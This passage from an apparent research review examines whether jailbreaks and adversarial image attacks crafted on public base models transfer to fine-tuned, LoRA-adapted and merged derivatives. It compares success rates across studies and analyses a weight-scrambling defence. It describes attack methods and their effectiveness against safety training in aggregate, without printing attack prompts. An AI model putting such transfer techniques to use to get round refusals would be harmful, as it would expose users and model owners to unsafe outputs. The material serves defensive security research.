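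An attack's success on the base did not reliably predict its success on the derivatives. With ResNet101, a perturbation built from the base's classification decisions caused errors on 88% of ImageNet images but only 44% of images in the derivatives' datasets. The first-layer attack caused errors on 37% of ImageNet images and 67% of images in the derivatives' datasets.

However, both the weights and the images change between those tests. The attacker fixes δ in advance using ImageNet photographs, then applies it to images of flowers, aircraft and house numbers. Ban and Dong's analysis suggests that the change of images matters a great deal. On ResNet101, the gradients that different photographs gave for the perturbation had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the attack based on classification decisions. A perturbation that hardly depends on the photograph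 should carry over to new images even if fine-tuning changes no weights.

This explanation is weaker for MAE, where the first-layer attack had an average cosine of 0.14, barely above the 0.13 of a rival attack that caused far fewer errors.

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by crafting a separate perturbation for each test image. MAE was then the only model whose early layers were the easiest to disrupt. PAP was also most effective against MAE, producing an error rate of 95% on its fully fine-tuned derivatives, compared with 34% for AugReg and 23% for DINO.

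They suggest that the cause is how each base learned. MAE learned to reconstruct images, so its later layers depend heavily on low-level detail. The other two learned to group images by content, which happens in deeper layers. A good layer to attack is therefore one that fine-tuning leaves mostly intact and that a small perturbation can disturb. Fine-tuning often leaves the first layers mostly intact, but a small perturbation can't always disturb them.

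The idea also works less well for language models. Tan and colleagues adapted Ban and Dong's method to jailbreak prompts, but it transferred less well than an attack they designed for language models. They think this is probably because changing words differs too much from changing pixels. Fine-tuned language models may not have the same pattern of changes either. Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights spread across all layers, while Biderman and colleagues found the highest-rank changes in the middle layers.

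### Attacks between differently tuned siblings

Ruan and colleagues compared five kinds of siblings, which are models derived from the same base, in this case a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For each of 19 datasets, they trained every kind on the same 1,000 images, crafted attacks on one sibling and tested them on the others. The table shows average accuracy. Below the first row, the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows white-box attacks.

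| Attack crafted on | New head | Prompt tuning | Inserted adapters | AdaptFormer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.3% | 59.5% | 67.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| New head | 23.0% | 37.1% | 52.8% | 49.8% | 53.1% |
| Prompt tuning | 29.9% | 25.3% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 53.0% |
| Inserted adapters | 36.7% | 43.3% | 31.3% | 40.7% | 49.1% |
| AdaptFormer | 32.3% | 39.9% | 40.1% | 31.0% | 47.8% |
| LoRA | 37.3% | 44.3% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 32.0% |

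LoRA kept the highest average accuracy under attacks from the other four siblings, at 50.8%, compared with 48.8% for inserted adapters and 47.4% for AdaptFormer. Ruan and colleagues concluded that LoRA best resists attacks from its siblings.

That ranking depends on which siblings the attacks came from. Inserted adapters and AdaptFormer both add small bottleneck networks to each layer, and attacks between them transferred unusually well. The test included no method that similar to LoRA. Attacks from the new head and from prompt tuning give a fairer comparison, because neither method resembles LoRA or the two adapters. Those attacks lowered the scores of LoRA and the inserted adapters by about 15 points each, and AdaptFormer's by about 19.

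An attack from a sibling also differs from one crafted on the base. In the first-order approximation, with g0 for the base's gradient, the gradients of siblings A and B are roughly

g0 + M·Δ_A and g0 + M·Δ_B

One gradient shift separates the base from B, but two separate B from its sibling A. Suppose each shift is half as long as the base's gradient, and perpendicular both to that gradient and to the other shift. The cosine similarity with B's gradient is then 0.89 for the base and 0.80 for A, so the base is the better model for crafting an attack on B. If A and B have learned exactly the same shift, their gradients are identical and A is the better choice.

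The siblings in this experiment learned from the same data and seem closer to the second case. Attacks from the two kinds of adapter lowered the LoRA model's accuracy by 19 and 20 points. An attack from the frozen base with a new head, the closest to an attack from the base itself, lowered it by 15. The head-only model was also the least accurate of the five, which may have made its gradients less useful. An outsider without the owner's training data couldn't build these siblings.

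Models fine-tuned from the same base on different data are a more realistic source of attacks, but limited evidence suggests they are a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one network on MNIST and another on USPS, both from a base trained on house numbers. Attacks built on the MNIST network reduced the USPS network's accuracy to 70.59%. When they instead fine-tuned a USPS network from an MNIST base, attacks built on that base reduced its accuracy to 17.53%. The comparison isn't exact because the two USPS networks started from different bases.

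LoRA's good results relative to related methods are therefore compatible with its exposure to attacks from the base. Ruan and colleagues didn't include a fully fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from their results whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning. Among the methods they tested, AdaptFormer was more exposed than LoRA, which is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' average results.

Their attack was also weak. It took five steps with a budget of 0.01, and accuracy was still 32.0% even when the attack used the LoRA model's own weights. Pulfer and colleagues used a stronger attack, also crafted on a frozen base with a new head, which reduced their LoRA derivatives' accuracy to 5.7%.

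### LoRA's rank and placement

Ruan and colleagues also varied LoRA's rank, but attacked each version using only its own weights. The attack lowered accuracy by 37.4 points at rank 4 and 32.0 at rank 64, and the drop shrank unevenly in between. A higher rank may make a model slightly harder to attack directly, but this experiment did not test how well attacks from the base would transfer.

Pulfer and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both attacked LoRA derivatives from the base, but neither group compared different ranks or target matrices. Arakelyan and colleagues didn't either in their 2025 experiment on frozen and fully trained bases. An owner therefore can't infer from these results that a rank-64 adapter blocks transfer better than a rank-8 one.

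If an owner puts adapters only in the last four layers of a 12-layer model, the first eight layers compute exactly what they do in the base. An attack designed on the base to change the eighth layer's activations will therefore change them exactly as planned, whatever the adapters' rank. A rank-1 adapter in the first layer removes that certainty, even though it trains far fewer weights than high-rank adapters in the last four layers.

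However, losing exact agreement with the base may not protect the model much. Owners usually apply LoRA throughout the network, so most LoRA derivatives have no long run of unchanged layers, yet attacks developed on the base still work well against them. To test whether placement matters in practice, researchers would need to move adapters of the same rank from late layers to early ones, keep the size of the weight change constant, and run the same attacks on each version.

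## Do fine-tuned language models inherit jailbreaks, and does LoRA change that?

Jailbreak prompts crafted on a public chat model often work on models fine-tuned from it, and prompts from the strongest attack usually do. Tan and colleagues ran the main experiment comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning and found little difference, with LoRA derivatives about two points more vulnerable. But they fine-tuned the models only lightly and tested the LoRA derivatives against only one attack, so the gap could be wider in other settings.

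### Eight chat models and 40 derivatives

Tan and colleagues started from eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, two generations of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Baichuan 2. They fully fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless datasets, which gave 40 derivatives. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol contain programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned each chat model on Alpaca with LoRA, using rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices.

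The attacker did not send any test prompts to the derivatives. The main test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. A language model judged the replies. To check its judgments, two people read 50 replies it had counted as successes, all from one Llama 2 derivative. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and vaguer harmful content in the other 13.

Without a jailbreak, both the bases and the derivatives refused nearly every request, so the fine-tuning doesn't seem to have weakened their refusals.

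The table shows the results of PGP, the attack Tan and colleagues designed for this setting. The averages are calculated from their figures for each model and cover all eight bases and the derivatives tuned on Alpaca.

| Model attacked | Average success | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.5% | 82–100% |
| LoRA | 77.0% | 66–85% |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.1% | 62–83% |
| Full fine-tuning, 8-bit weights | 76.3% | 62–86% |
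| Full fine-tuning, 4-bit weights | 73.5% | 57–82% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 54–76% |

The scores for derivatives count only prompts that also worked on the base, so dividing them by the base's score gives the share of the base's working jailbreaks that also worked on the derivatives. This was 81% with LoRA and 79% with full fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues may have generated the prompts for the bases and the derivatives separately, so this calculation assumes the two sets were about equally strong.

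The subject of the fine-tuning made little difference. Averaged over the eight models, PGP's success against fully fine-tuned derivatives ranged from 73.1% for those tuned on Dolly to 78.3% for those tuned on GSM8K, so models tuned on mathematics problems were no safer than those tuned on general conversation. Results were similar on two other sets of harmful requests, averaging 73.6% and 82.7% over all 40 derivatives, compared with 75.9% on AdvBench.

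Storing the weights in fewer bits, which owners do to save memory, didn't help much either. Reinforcement learning helped more, lowering PGP's success on all eight models by 5 to 13 points. The extra training may have moved the models further from their bases. Alternatively, the reward model, which scores answers by human preference, may have given refusals higher scores, making the models harder to jailbreak by any route. White-box attacks on these models would help tell these explanations apart, but Tan and colleagues didn't report any.

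### Is the two-point gap real?

The LoRA derivative was more exposed than the fully fine-tuned one for seven of the bases, by 1 to 4 points, and tied with it for Gemma. Each score is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6, so none of these differences means much on its own. The average gap is 1.9 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.2 if the scores are independent.

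The consistent direction is better evidence. If the two methods were equally safe, all seven untied comparisons would favor the same method only about once in 64 tries. However, the comparisons use the same 100 requests and seem to rest on one training run per model, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent experiments.

Rounding a fine-tuned model's weights to 8 bits changed PGP's success rate by up to 6 points on a single model, more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning did on any of the eight models.

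A more serious concern is that full fine-tuning may have changed the weights too little for its results to differ much from LoRA's. Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and made one pass over the data, which is 1,250 updates for Alpaca's 20,000 examples in batches of 16. Longer training and other learning rates, tested on one base, changed the result little, but even those models' weights probably changed much less than those of a heavily retrained model like Composer 2.

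The paper doesn't give the learning rate for its LoRA runs. If Tan and colleagues used the same low rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, instead of the much higher rate that suits LoRA, the adapters may have learned little. The experiment may therefore have compared two small changes to the base model's weights, which would give similar results.

PGP may also be the wrong attack for detecting a difference. It is designed to find jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning, so it could succeed on both kinds of derivative even if one had changed considerably more. In image experiments, Zheng and colleagues found a much smaller gap with their strongest attack than with a weaker one. Tan and colleagues didn't report results for weaker attacks on their LoRA derivatives. *Snare* (2026) reports that prompts optimised on the base failed on LoRA versions, but those adapters are part of a defence.

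### The choice of attack matters far more

The next table compares PGP with four earlier automated attacks. The scores for derivatives are averages over all 40 fully fine-tuned models.

| Attack | On the base | From the base to the derivative | Crafted on the derivative itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 48.0% | 21.9% | 49.8% |
| AutoDAN | 59.5% | 37.3% | 60.3% |
| TUJA | 69.4% | 29.0% | Not reported |
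| SCAV | 73.9% | 50.0% | Not reported |
| PGP | 94.5% | 75.9% | Not reported |

PGP's success rate against the same fine-tuned models was 54 percentage points higher than that of GCG, the standard attack in this literature. An owner who tested only with GCG would conclude that fine-tuning had blocked more than half of the jailbreaks.

The last column shows that fine-tuning didn't make the models harder to attack in general. GCG and AutoDAN both worked slightly better when their prompts were crafted on the derivatives' own weights than they had on the bases, so the drop in GCG's success from 48.0% to 21.9% came from prompts transferring imperfectly from the bases to the derivatives. Keeping the delta private cuts a GCG attacker's success by more than half.

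The scoring rule somewhat exaggerates that loss because it excludes the 52% of GCG prompts that failed on the base model, but only 5.5% of PGP prompts.

If the margin argument is right, an attack that breaks the base by a larger margin should survive more fine-tuning. The table supports this only in part. PGP and SCAV had the highest success on the base and kept the largest shares of it after fine-tuning, 80% and 68%. TUJA also broke the bases much more often than GCG did, but it kept only 42% of its success, slightly less than GCG's 46%. However, success on the base is only a rough guide to margin.

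Unlike the other attacks, PGP also used substitute models. For each derivative under attack, Tan and colleagues used four substitutes fine-tuned from the same base on the other datasets. Against one Llama 2 derivative, PGP succeeded 59% of the time with one substitute and 67% with three, while GCG, which used none, succeeded 26% of the time. The substitutes don't need to resemble the target. Adding one trained on programming didn't improve the result against a derivative tuned on CodeAlpaca.

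For the smaller Llama 2 model, access to the base was more useful to attackers than access to the derivatives. PAIR and TAP, which query a model repeatedly, had average success rates of 0% and 4% on its five derivatives. PGP averaged 69.6% without queries and 79.4% with them. But Llama 2 is unusually resistant to query-based attacks. PAIR succeeded 47% of the time on DeepSeek's base, so the advantage of base access is probably smaller for other models.

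### How much of the weakness comes from the base?

Tan and colleagues crafted PGP prompts on each base model and sent them to the Alpaca derivatives of the other base models to separate inherited weaknesses from general ones.

Prompts from the matching base usually did best, but prompts crafted on the older Qwen model did better on DeepSeek's derivative than in the matching case. Prompts from an unrelated base were often effective too, with success rates above 60% for many pairs. Much of PGP's 75.1% success therefore reflects a weakness that many chat models share. An attacker who guesses the wrong base succeeds somewhat less often, but can still often succeed.

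For comparison, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks with its own experiments, found that the most transferable attack it tested had an average transfer rate of about 43% between models. PGP's results between unrelated models are often well above that, though the studies used different models and attacks.

Matching the base matters more for GCG. One version crafts prompts on the smaller Llama 2 chat model together with Vicuna, another chat model from the same family. Its prompts succeeded 40.2% of the time on derivatives of that Llama 2 model, but averaged 9.2% on derivatives of the other seven bases. On derivatives of the larger Llama 2 model, they succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for GCG prompts crafted on the larger model itself. The two Llama 2 models come from the same developer and generation but were trained separately.

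Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied the effect of the training run directly. They took 75 models with 1 billion weights each, three for each of 25 mixtures of pretraining data. The three models for each mixture differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 public jailbreak prompts.

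Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data differed as well. Changing the run therefore lowered the correlation about five times as much as also changing the data did.

Even when training was repeated with the original seed, on different hardware and software, the resulting models agreed with the original barely more than models trained with a new seed did. Someone who knows exactly how a developer trained a base still can't reproduce its particular weaknesses, so the attacker's advantage comes from being able to download the weights.

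This is independent evidence that weaknesses pass from a base to its descendants, but not a direct test of private derivatives. Chang and colleagues compared siblings with each other, not with their base, and the closest siblings had the same safety training. An owner's private data would probably make a derivative differ more. The study didn't include LoRA.

Their results help explain why PGP does so well from the wrong base. Chang and colleagues found that the 10% of prompts that broke each model most often broke its sibling 99.4% as often, and broke a model from another training run on the same data 93.1% as often. The strongest jailbreaks therefore work on nearly all of these models. Sharing a training run makes more difference to which jailbreak works best. When Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates, the best one for a model was also the best for its sibling in 67% of pairs,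 but for a model from another run on the same data in only 27%.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a similar pattern among 20 public chat models. They tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts and measured how similar the models' activations were on harmless text. A prompt's strength against one model better predicted whether it would break another when the two had similar activations. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, but jailbreaks did not transfer poorly between any highly similar pair.

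They then made some pairs more alike by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. After this training, jailbreaks crafted on the imitator worked better on the original, which makes it more likely that similarity contributes to transfer rather than just accompanying it. A derivative and its base should be among the most similar pairs unless fine-tuning changes the model a great deal.

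Model developers can also use inherited weaknesses to detect models built from a particular base. *ProFLingo* (2024) does this with queries crafted to make the base give a chosen wrong answer. If a suspect model gives that answer much more often than unrelated models do, it probably comes from the same base. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that later versions of such tests survive fine-tuning better.

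*ProFLingo* also found that queries built around one prompt template (the fixed text around a user's message) worked less well on derivatives with a different one. Tan and colleagues saw no such loss for PGP when they changed the format of the fine-tuning examples. PGP's success rate on the smaller Llama 2 model was 69% with one format and 73% with another.

### Smaller, larger and merged models

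PGP also worked on fully fine-tuned derivatives of smaller models. Its success rate averaged 78% and 80% for two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and 62% for one with 3 billion.

For the two models with 70 billion weights, Tan and colleagues used only LoRA, because of the cost of full fine-tuning. Comparing LoRA derivatives tuned on Alpaca shows how success changed with size:

| Family | 7–8 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
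|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 72% | 66% | 61% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | Not available | 56% |

Larger models look safer, especially in the Llama 3 family. But Tan and colleagues don't report PGP's success on the 70-billion-weight bases, so we can't tell whether fewer jailbreaks survived fine-tuning or fewer worked in the first place. We also can't tell from these results whether full fine-tuning would have protected the larger models better than LoRA did.

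Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, extended the work to merged models. Merging combines the weights of several derivatives without further training, and in its simplest form the new delta is a weighted sum of the old ones:

merged delta = a₁ × (delta 1) + a₂ × (delta 2)

They fine-tuned six of the same bases on the same five datasets and merged the derivatives in pairs. The attacker knew the base but not which derivatives the owner had merged, or how. An attack designed for this setting succeeded 72.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.1% for GCG prompts crafted on the base. It succeeded much less often when the attacker used the wrong base.

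Inheritance may not fully explain the merged models' vulnerability to this attack, because the individual derivatives were substantially less vulnerable. Combining two deltas seems to have weakened safety training that each derivative had kept. The study shares authors and base models with the first one, so it isn't an independent replication.

The newest of the eight main bases, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the LoRA comparison on the much larger models that companies now customise, such as Kimi K2.5.

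### Image jailbreaks depend on which part the owner trained

A vision-language model usually has three parts: a vision encoder that processes the image, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of trained and frozen parts in Qwen2-VL.

The earlier paper *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) suggested that image jailbreaks transfer only between very similar models. Images crafted on eight closely related models at once were highly effective on most of the other models in the same group, but had no effect on one that differed in having two stages of training.

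Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL to be safer on the 3,927 examples described earlier. The table shows how often jailbreaks crafted on the base model made each version begin its reply with the attacker's chosen phrase and not refuse. The ranges for ordinary attack images cover four limits on how much the pixels could change.

| Parts trained | Ordinary images, 2 billion weights | Ordinary images, 7 billion weights | Stronger attack, 2 billion weights | Stronger attack, 7 billion weights |
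|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base) | 80–95% | 85–99% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 27–52% | 41–71% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Language model and projector | 24–47% | 43–65% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0% | 0% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Whether ordinary attack images still work on a fine-tuned model depends on whether the owner trained the vision encoder. If the encoder is frozen, the fine-tuned model encodes the image exactly as the base does, and many attacks still work after safety training of the language model. Training the projector as well made little difference. When the encoder was trained, none of the ordinary images worked.

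The stronger attack reduces this difference to a few points, much as PGP does for text. It can also make a model produce more than a set phrase. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model an attack image and the opening of a text to continue, but left out the instruction that the attack normally adds to the prompt. The model wrote something toxic 58% of the time, compared with 15% without an image and 8–11% with ordinary attack images.

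Wang and colleagues didn't test LoRA. An owner who adapts only the language model with LoRA would leave the encoder frozen, so even ordinary attack images might still work. Adapters in the encoder would change how the model processes images, but it is unknown whether a small adapter would change this enough to stop those attacks.

The images still depend on the base model. Those crafted on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. When Tan and colleagues adapted the method used to make the images to text, it did only slightly better than GCG on the fully fine-tuned derivatives, averaging 25.2% against 21.9%.

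### When fine-tuning itself weakens refusals

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 205,000 general question-and-answer examples. This raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse, without any attack, from 0.4% to 45.4%.

This can completely change how well an attack seems to survive. With the smallest changes to the pixels, ordinary attack images gave these results:

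| Measure of success | Base | Derivative | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply that isn't a refusal | 96.8% | 91.0% | 94% |
| A reply that begins with the attacker's phrase | 84.7% | 3.5% | 4% |

The images still raised the share of replies that weren't refusals from 45.4% to 91.0%, but they had almost lost the specific effect the attacker designed them to have. Counting every non-refusal as a successful transfer would hide that loss.

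LoRA may loosen refusals more than full fine-tuning does. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), preference tuning on harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. The success rate was 84.6% with LoRA and 63.3% with full fine-tuning. The researchers chose the examples to make the model comply, and the gap doesn't measure how well jailbreaks crafted on the base model work.

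A well-meaning owner could run into the same problem. In another test, similar tuning was meant to stop the model from refusing safe requests. It cut those refusals from 8.8% to 0.4%, but raised compliance with harmful requests from 11.3% to 87.3%.

Tan and colleagues' test without jailbreaks makes it unlikely that weaker refusals explain their main results. But they don't report that test separately for the LoRA derivatives, so slightly weaker refusals could explain some of the two-point gap.

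## Do longer training, higher learning rates and greater weight distance reduce transfer?

In the one language-model experiment that varied both training length and learning rate, neither had much effect on how many jailbreaks still worked after fine-tuning. Longer training and higher learning rates usually move a derivative's weights further from the base's, but those runs probably produced only small weight changes. Nobody seems to have published a plot of attack success against distance from the base that includes large changes. Distance alone can't protect a model, because some very large changes to the weights leave its behaviour exactly as it was.

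### How far training can move a weight

Adam, the usual algorithm for fine-tuning language models, changes each weight at each step by

learning rate × (recent average gradient / recent typical size of the gradient)

The fraction is rarely much larger than 1, so a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step, however large or small its gradient is. If every step goes in the same direction, the total movement can reach roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. If the directions are random, the steps mostly cancel, and the typical movement is roughly the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps.

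The one-pass full fine-tuning runs of Tan and colleagues on Alpaca took 1,250 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which gives:

ceiling: 1,250 × 0.00001 = 0.0125

random steps: √1,250 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00035

Whether these figures are large depends on the size of the weights. Most matrices in Llama-2-7B take 4,096 inputs, and a layer keeps its activations at about the same scale if its weights have a typical size of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The ceiling is 80% of that size, and the random-step figure is 2%. Real training falls between the two, probably nearer the lower figure for most weights, because different batches often move a weight in different directions.

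These are only estimates of scale, because Tan and colleagues name neither their optimiser nor their learning-rate schedule. A schedule that lowers the rate steadily to zero would halve the ceiling. One step is also about 1/1,600 of a typical weight, so it would be lost to rounding in 16-bit storage unless the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

The next table applies the same calculation to other settings, with Alpaca's 20,000 examples in batches of 16 as before.

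| Learning rate | Passes over the data | Ceiling | Random steps | Random steps as a share of a typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.00035 | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 3 | 0.0375 | 0.00061 | 4% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.0011 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0035 | 23% |

The last column also estimates relative weight distance, which is the norm of the change in weights divided by the norm of the base's weights. If training steps go in random directions, raising the learning rate tenfold moves the weights as far as training for a hundred times as long at the original rate.

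A short full fine-tuning run can therefore change the model's weights by a smaller fraction of their norm than a LoRA adapter changes the matrices it adapts. The two GPT-3 adapters that Hu and colleagues measured changed their matrix by 6% and 11% of its norm.

For LoRA, Adam moves the entries of B and A, and the delta is their scaled product. Take rank 8 with α = 16, a common choice. With the usual random start, the entries of A have a typical size of about 0.009 in a model of this width. After 1,250 random steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, the entries of B, which start at zero, have a typical size of 0.0035. The typical entry of the delta is then

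(16/8) × √8 × 0.0035 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00018

That is half the full fine-tuning figure at a learning rate of 0.00001. If LoRA also used 0.00001, its delta would be only a twentieth as large as full fine-tuning's. This fits Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times full fine-tuning's. The LoRA learning rate that Tan and colleagues used is unknown, so either figure could apply to the adapters they tested.

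### Ten times as many updates made no visible difference

Tan and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the training recipe by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on Alpaca with several learning rates and numbers of training passes. They kept the data, optimiser, batch size and random seed the same. PGP's success rate stayed roughly the same, with no systematic difference between settings.

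They describe the settings as reasonable variations on an ordinary recipe and report no weight distances for them. The result is good evidence that another pass or two of training does little to reduce transfer, but weak evidence about the effect of large weight changes. At the default learning rate, even ten passes would move a typical weight by only 7% of its size if the steps were random, so a sweep can cover many ordinary recipes while staying close to the base.

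The main experiment also tests training length, though Tan and colleagues don't discuss this. They used the same learning rate and a single pass for all five datasets, which differ in size, so some derivatives received ten times as many updates as others. The table adds an estimate of how far a typical weight moved and PGP's success rate, averaged over the eight bases.

| Dataset | Examples | Updates | Random steps | PGP success |
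|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8,000 | 500 | 0.00022 | 78.3% |
| Dolly | 15,000 | 938 | 0.00031 | 73.1% |
| CodeEvol | 18,000 | 1,125 | 0.00034 | 76.3% |
| Alpaca | 20,000 | 1,250 | 0.00035 | 75.1% |
| CodeAlpaca | 80,000 | 5,000 | 0.00071 | 76.6% |

The models with 5,000 updates were less than two points safer than those with 500. CodeAlpaca gave the safer derivative for five of the bases and GSM8K for the other three, about what chance would produce. The paper may have swapped the sizes of the two programming datasets, since CodeAlpaca is usually distributed as about 20,000 examples. The success rates for the two datasets are so close that a swap wouldn't matter.

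The datasets differ in subject as well as size, so an opposite effect of subject could be masking an effect of training length. The estimated weight distance also varies only threefold across a tenfold range of updates, and it always stays below 5% of a typical weight. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet blocked most image attacks, but full fine-tuning on much smaller datasets often didn't, so any protective effect of distance is most likely to appear in runs far longer than these.

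### Robustness during training is a different quantity

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked robustness during fine-tuning for seven methods on six image datasets, and found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Methods that change little of the model, such as bias tuning, gave the best balance on simple datasets, while methods that adapt the attention layers did better on harder ones.

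But that study used white-box attacks, which measure how strongly each fine-tuned model responds to its own worst perturbation. The success of an attack transferred from the base also depends on whether the fine-tuned model is still most vulnerable in the same direction as the base.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Recall the image with three pixels, where the attacker follows the signs of the base's gradient (3, −1, 2), and suppose the gradient changes as follows during fine-tuning:

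| Stage | Gradient | White-box attack raises the loss by | Attack from the base raises the loss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, −1, 2) | 6ε | 6ε |
| Early in fine-tuning | (2, 1, 2) | 5ε | 3ε |
| Late in fine-tuning | (2, 4, 1) | 7ε | −ε |

By the end of training, the model is easier to attack than the base for anyone who has its weights, but an attack computed on the base slightly lowers the model's loss. A plot of white-box robustness would show the model becoming less robust late in training, even though it would be getting safer for an owner who keeps the weights private. White-box robustness can also improve without reducing transfer. If every entry of the model's gradient shrank by half, a white-box attack would be half as effective, but an attack computed on the base would still work as well as a white-box one.

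To measure how transfer changes during training, a study has to craft one set of attacks on the base model, test that same set on every saved checkpoint, and run white-box attacks for comparison.

### Why weight distance can't be the cause

The hidden units inside an MLP block have no natural order. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, with the weights into them in W₁ and the weights out of them in W₂:

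```
       5 0
W₁ =   0 1        W₂ =  1 2
```

For the input (1, 1), the hidden units take the values 5 and 1, and the output is 1 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 7. Now swap the two units, which means swapping the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂:

```
       0 1
W₁′ =  5 0        W₂′ =  2 1
```

The hidden values are now 1 and 5, and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 7. The output is also unchanged for every other input, even if each unit applies a nonlinear function. Yet the distance between W₁ and W₁′ is √52, or 141% of the norm of W₁.

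That percentage is typical, because shuffling the rows of a matrix moves it by about √2 times its own norm whenever the rows are nearly uncorrelated. Each MLP block of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, so an owner could shuffle them and produce a relative weight distance about 60 times the estimate for one pass over Alpaca. Shuffling the units doesn't change the function a model computes, and therefore doesn't change its input gradients. Every jailbreak that worked on the base would still work, as would every image attack on a shuffled vision model.

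A small weight distance can also mislead, because a small change in the weights may act on the activations that determine whether the model refuses. Distance is therefore at most a rough guide for comparing models derived from the same unshuffled base with similar training. Among those models, a larger distance usually means a larger change in the model's function.

### The scrambled models that resisted jailbreaks

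Tan and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all this. In their proposed defence, PGP-Guard, the owner scrambles the base before fine-tuning it and keeps the scrambling secret. The scrambling should leave the base's behaviour unchanged, but after ordinary fine-tuning, the derivatives resisted PGP far better than derivatives of the unscrambled base.

| Base | PGP success, ordinary derivatives | PGP success, scrambled before fine-tuning |
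|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 62.6% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 89.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, 7B | 71.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma, 7B | 67.2% | 23.4% |
| Baichuan 2, 7B | 85.6% | 33.8% |

Average attack success fell from 75.9% to 26.1%. No change of dataset, learning rate or training length in the experiments had nearly as large an effect.

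Their explanation is that a derivative inherits its weaknesses through the base's internal representations, and that scrambling gives the owner's copy different ones. But the proof by Gupta and colleagues implies that this rearrangement should weaken only attacks on the activations themselves. PGP uses the base's activations to guide its search, but it still attacks the derivative with a prompt. Before fine-tuning, exactly the same prompts should work on the scrambled base as on the public one, so any protection has to arise during fine-tuning.

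The scrambling has two parts. One shuffles the hidden units of every MLP block, as in the example above. The other rescales the attention blocks, multiplying some weights by random factors and dividing the weights they combine with by the same factors. Tan and colleagues always applied both, so their results don't show which one matters.

Shuffling can't be responsible, at least in theory. Adam treats each weight separately, and a weight's gradient depends on what it connects, not on its row number. If the data arrive in the same order, every weight in the shuffled model gets the same updates as it would have got in its original place. Writing θ for the ordinary weights after t steps, θ′ for the shuffled model's and P for the shuffle:

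θ′(0) = P·θ(0) implies θ′(t) = P·θ(t) for every t

The finished derivative differs from the ordinary one only in the order of its units, so it gives the same replies to the same prompts, apart from rounding errors.

Rescaling is different, because Adam moves large and small weights by about the same amount. Suppose two weights of 0.02 act only through their product, and training raises each by 0.00035. The product rises by 3.5%. If the owner first multiplies one weight by ten and divides the other by ten, the product is unchanged, but the weights are now 0.2 and 0.002. The same two steps raise their product by about 18%:

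unscaled: 0.02035 × 0.02035 = 0.000414

rescaled: 0.20035 × 0.00235 = 0.000471

Rescaling therefore acts like raising the learning rate unevenly, and the fine-tuned model's function may end up much further from the base's. This would explain the puzzle and is consistent with the argument about shuffling. It fits less well with the flat results in the learning-rate sweep, unless the random factors were large enough to move the model beyond the range the sweep covered. Tan and colleagues don't give the range of the factors.

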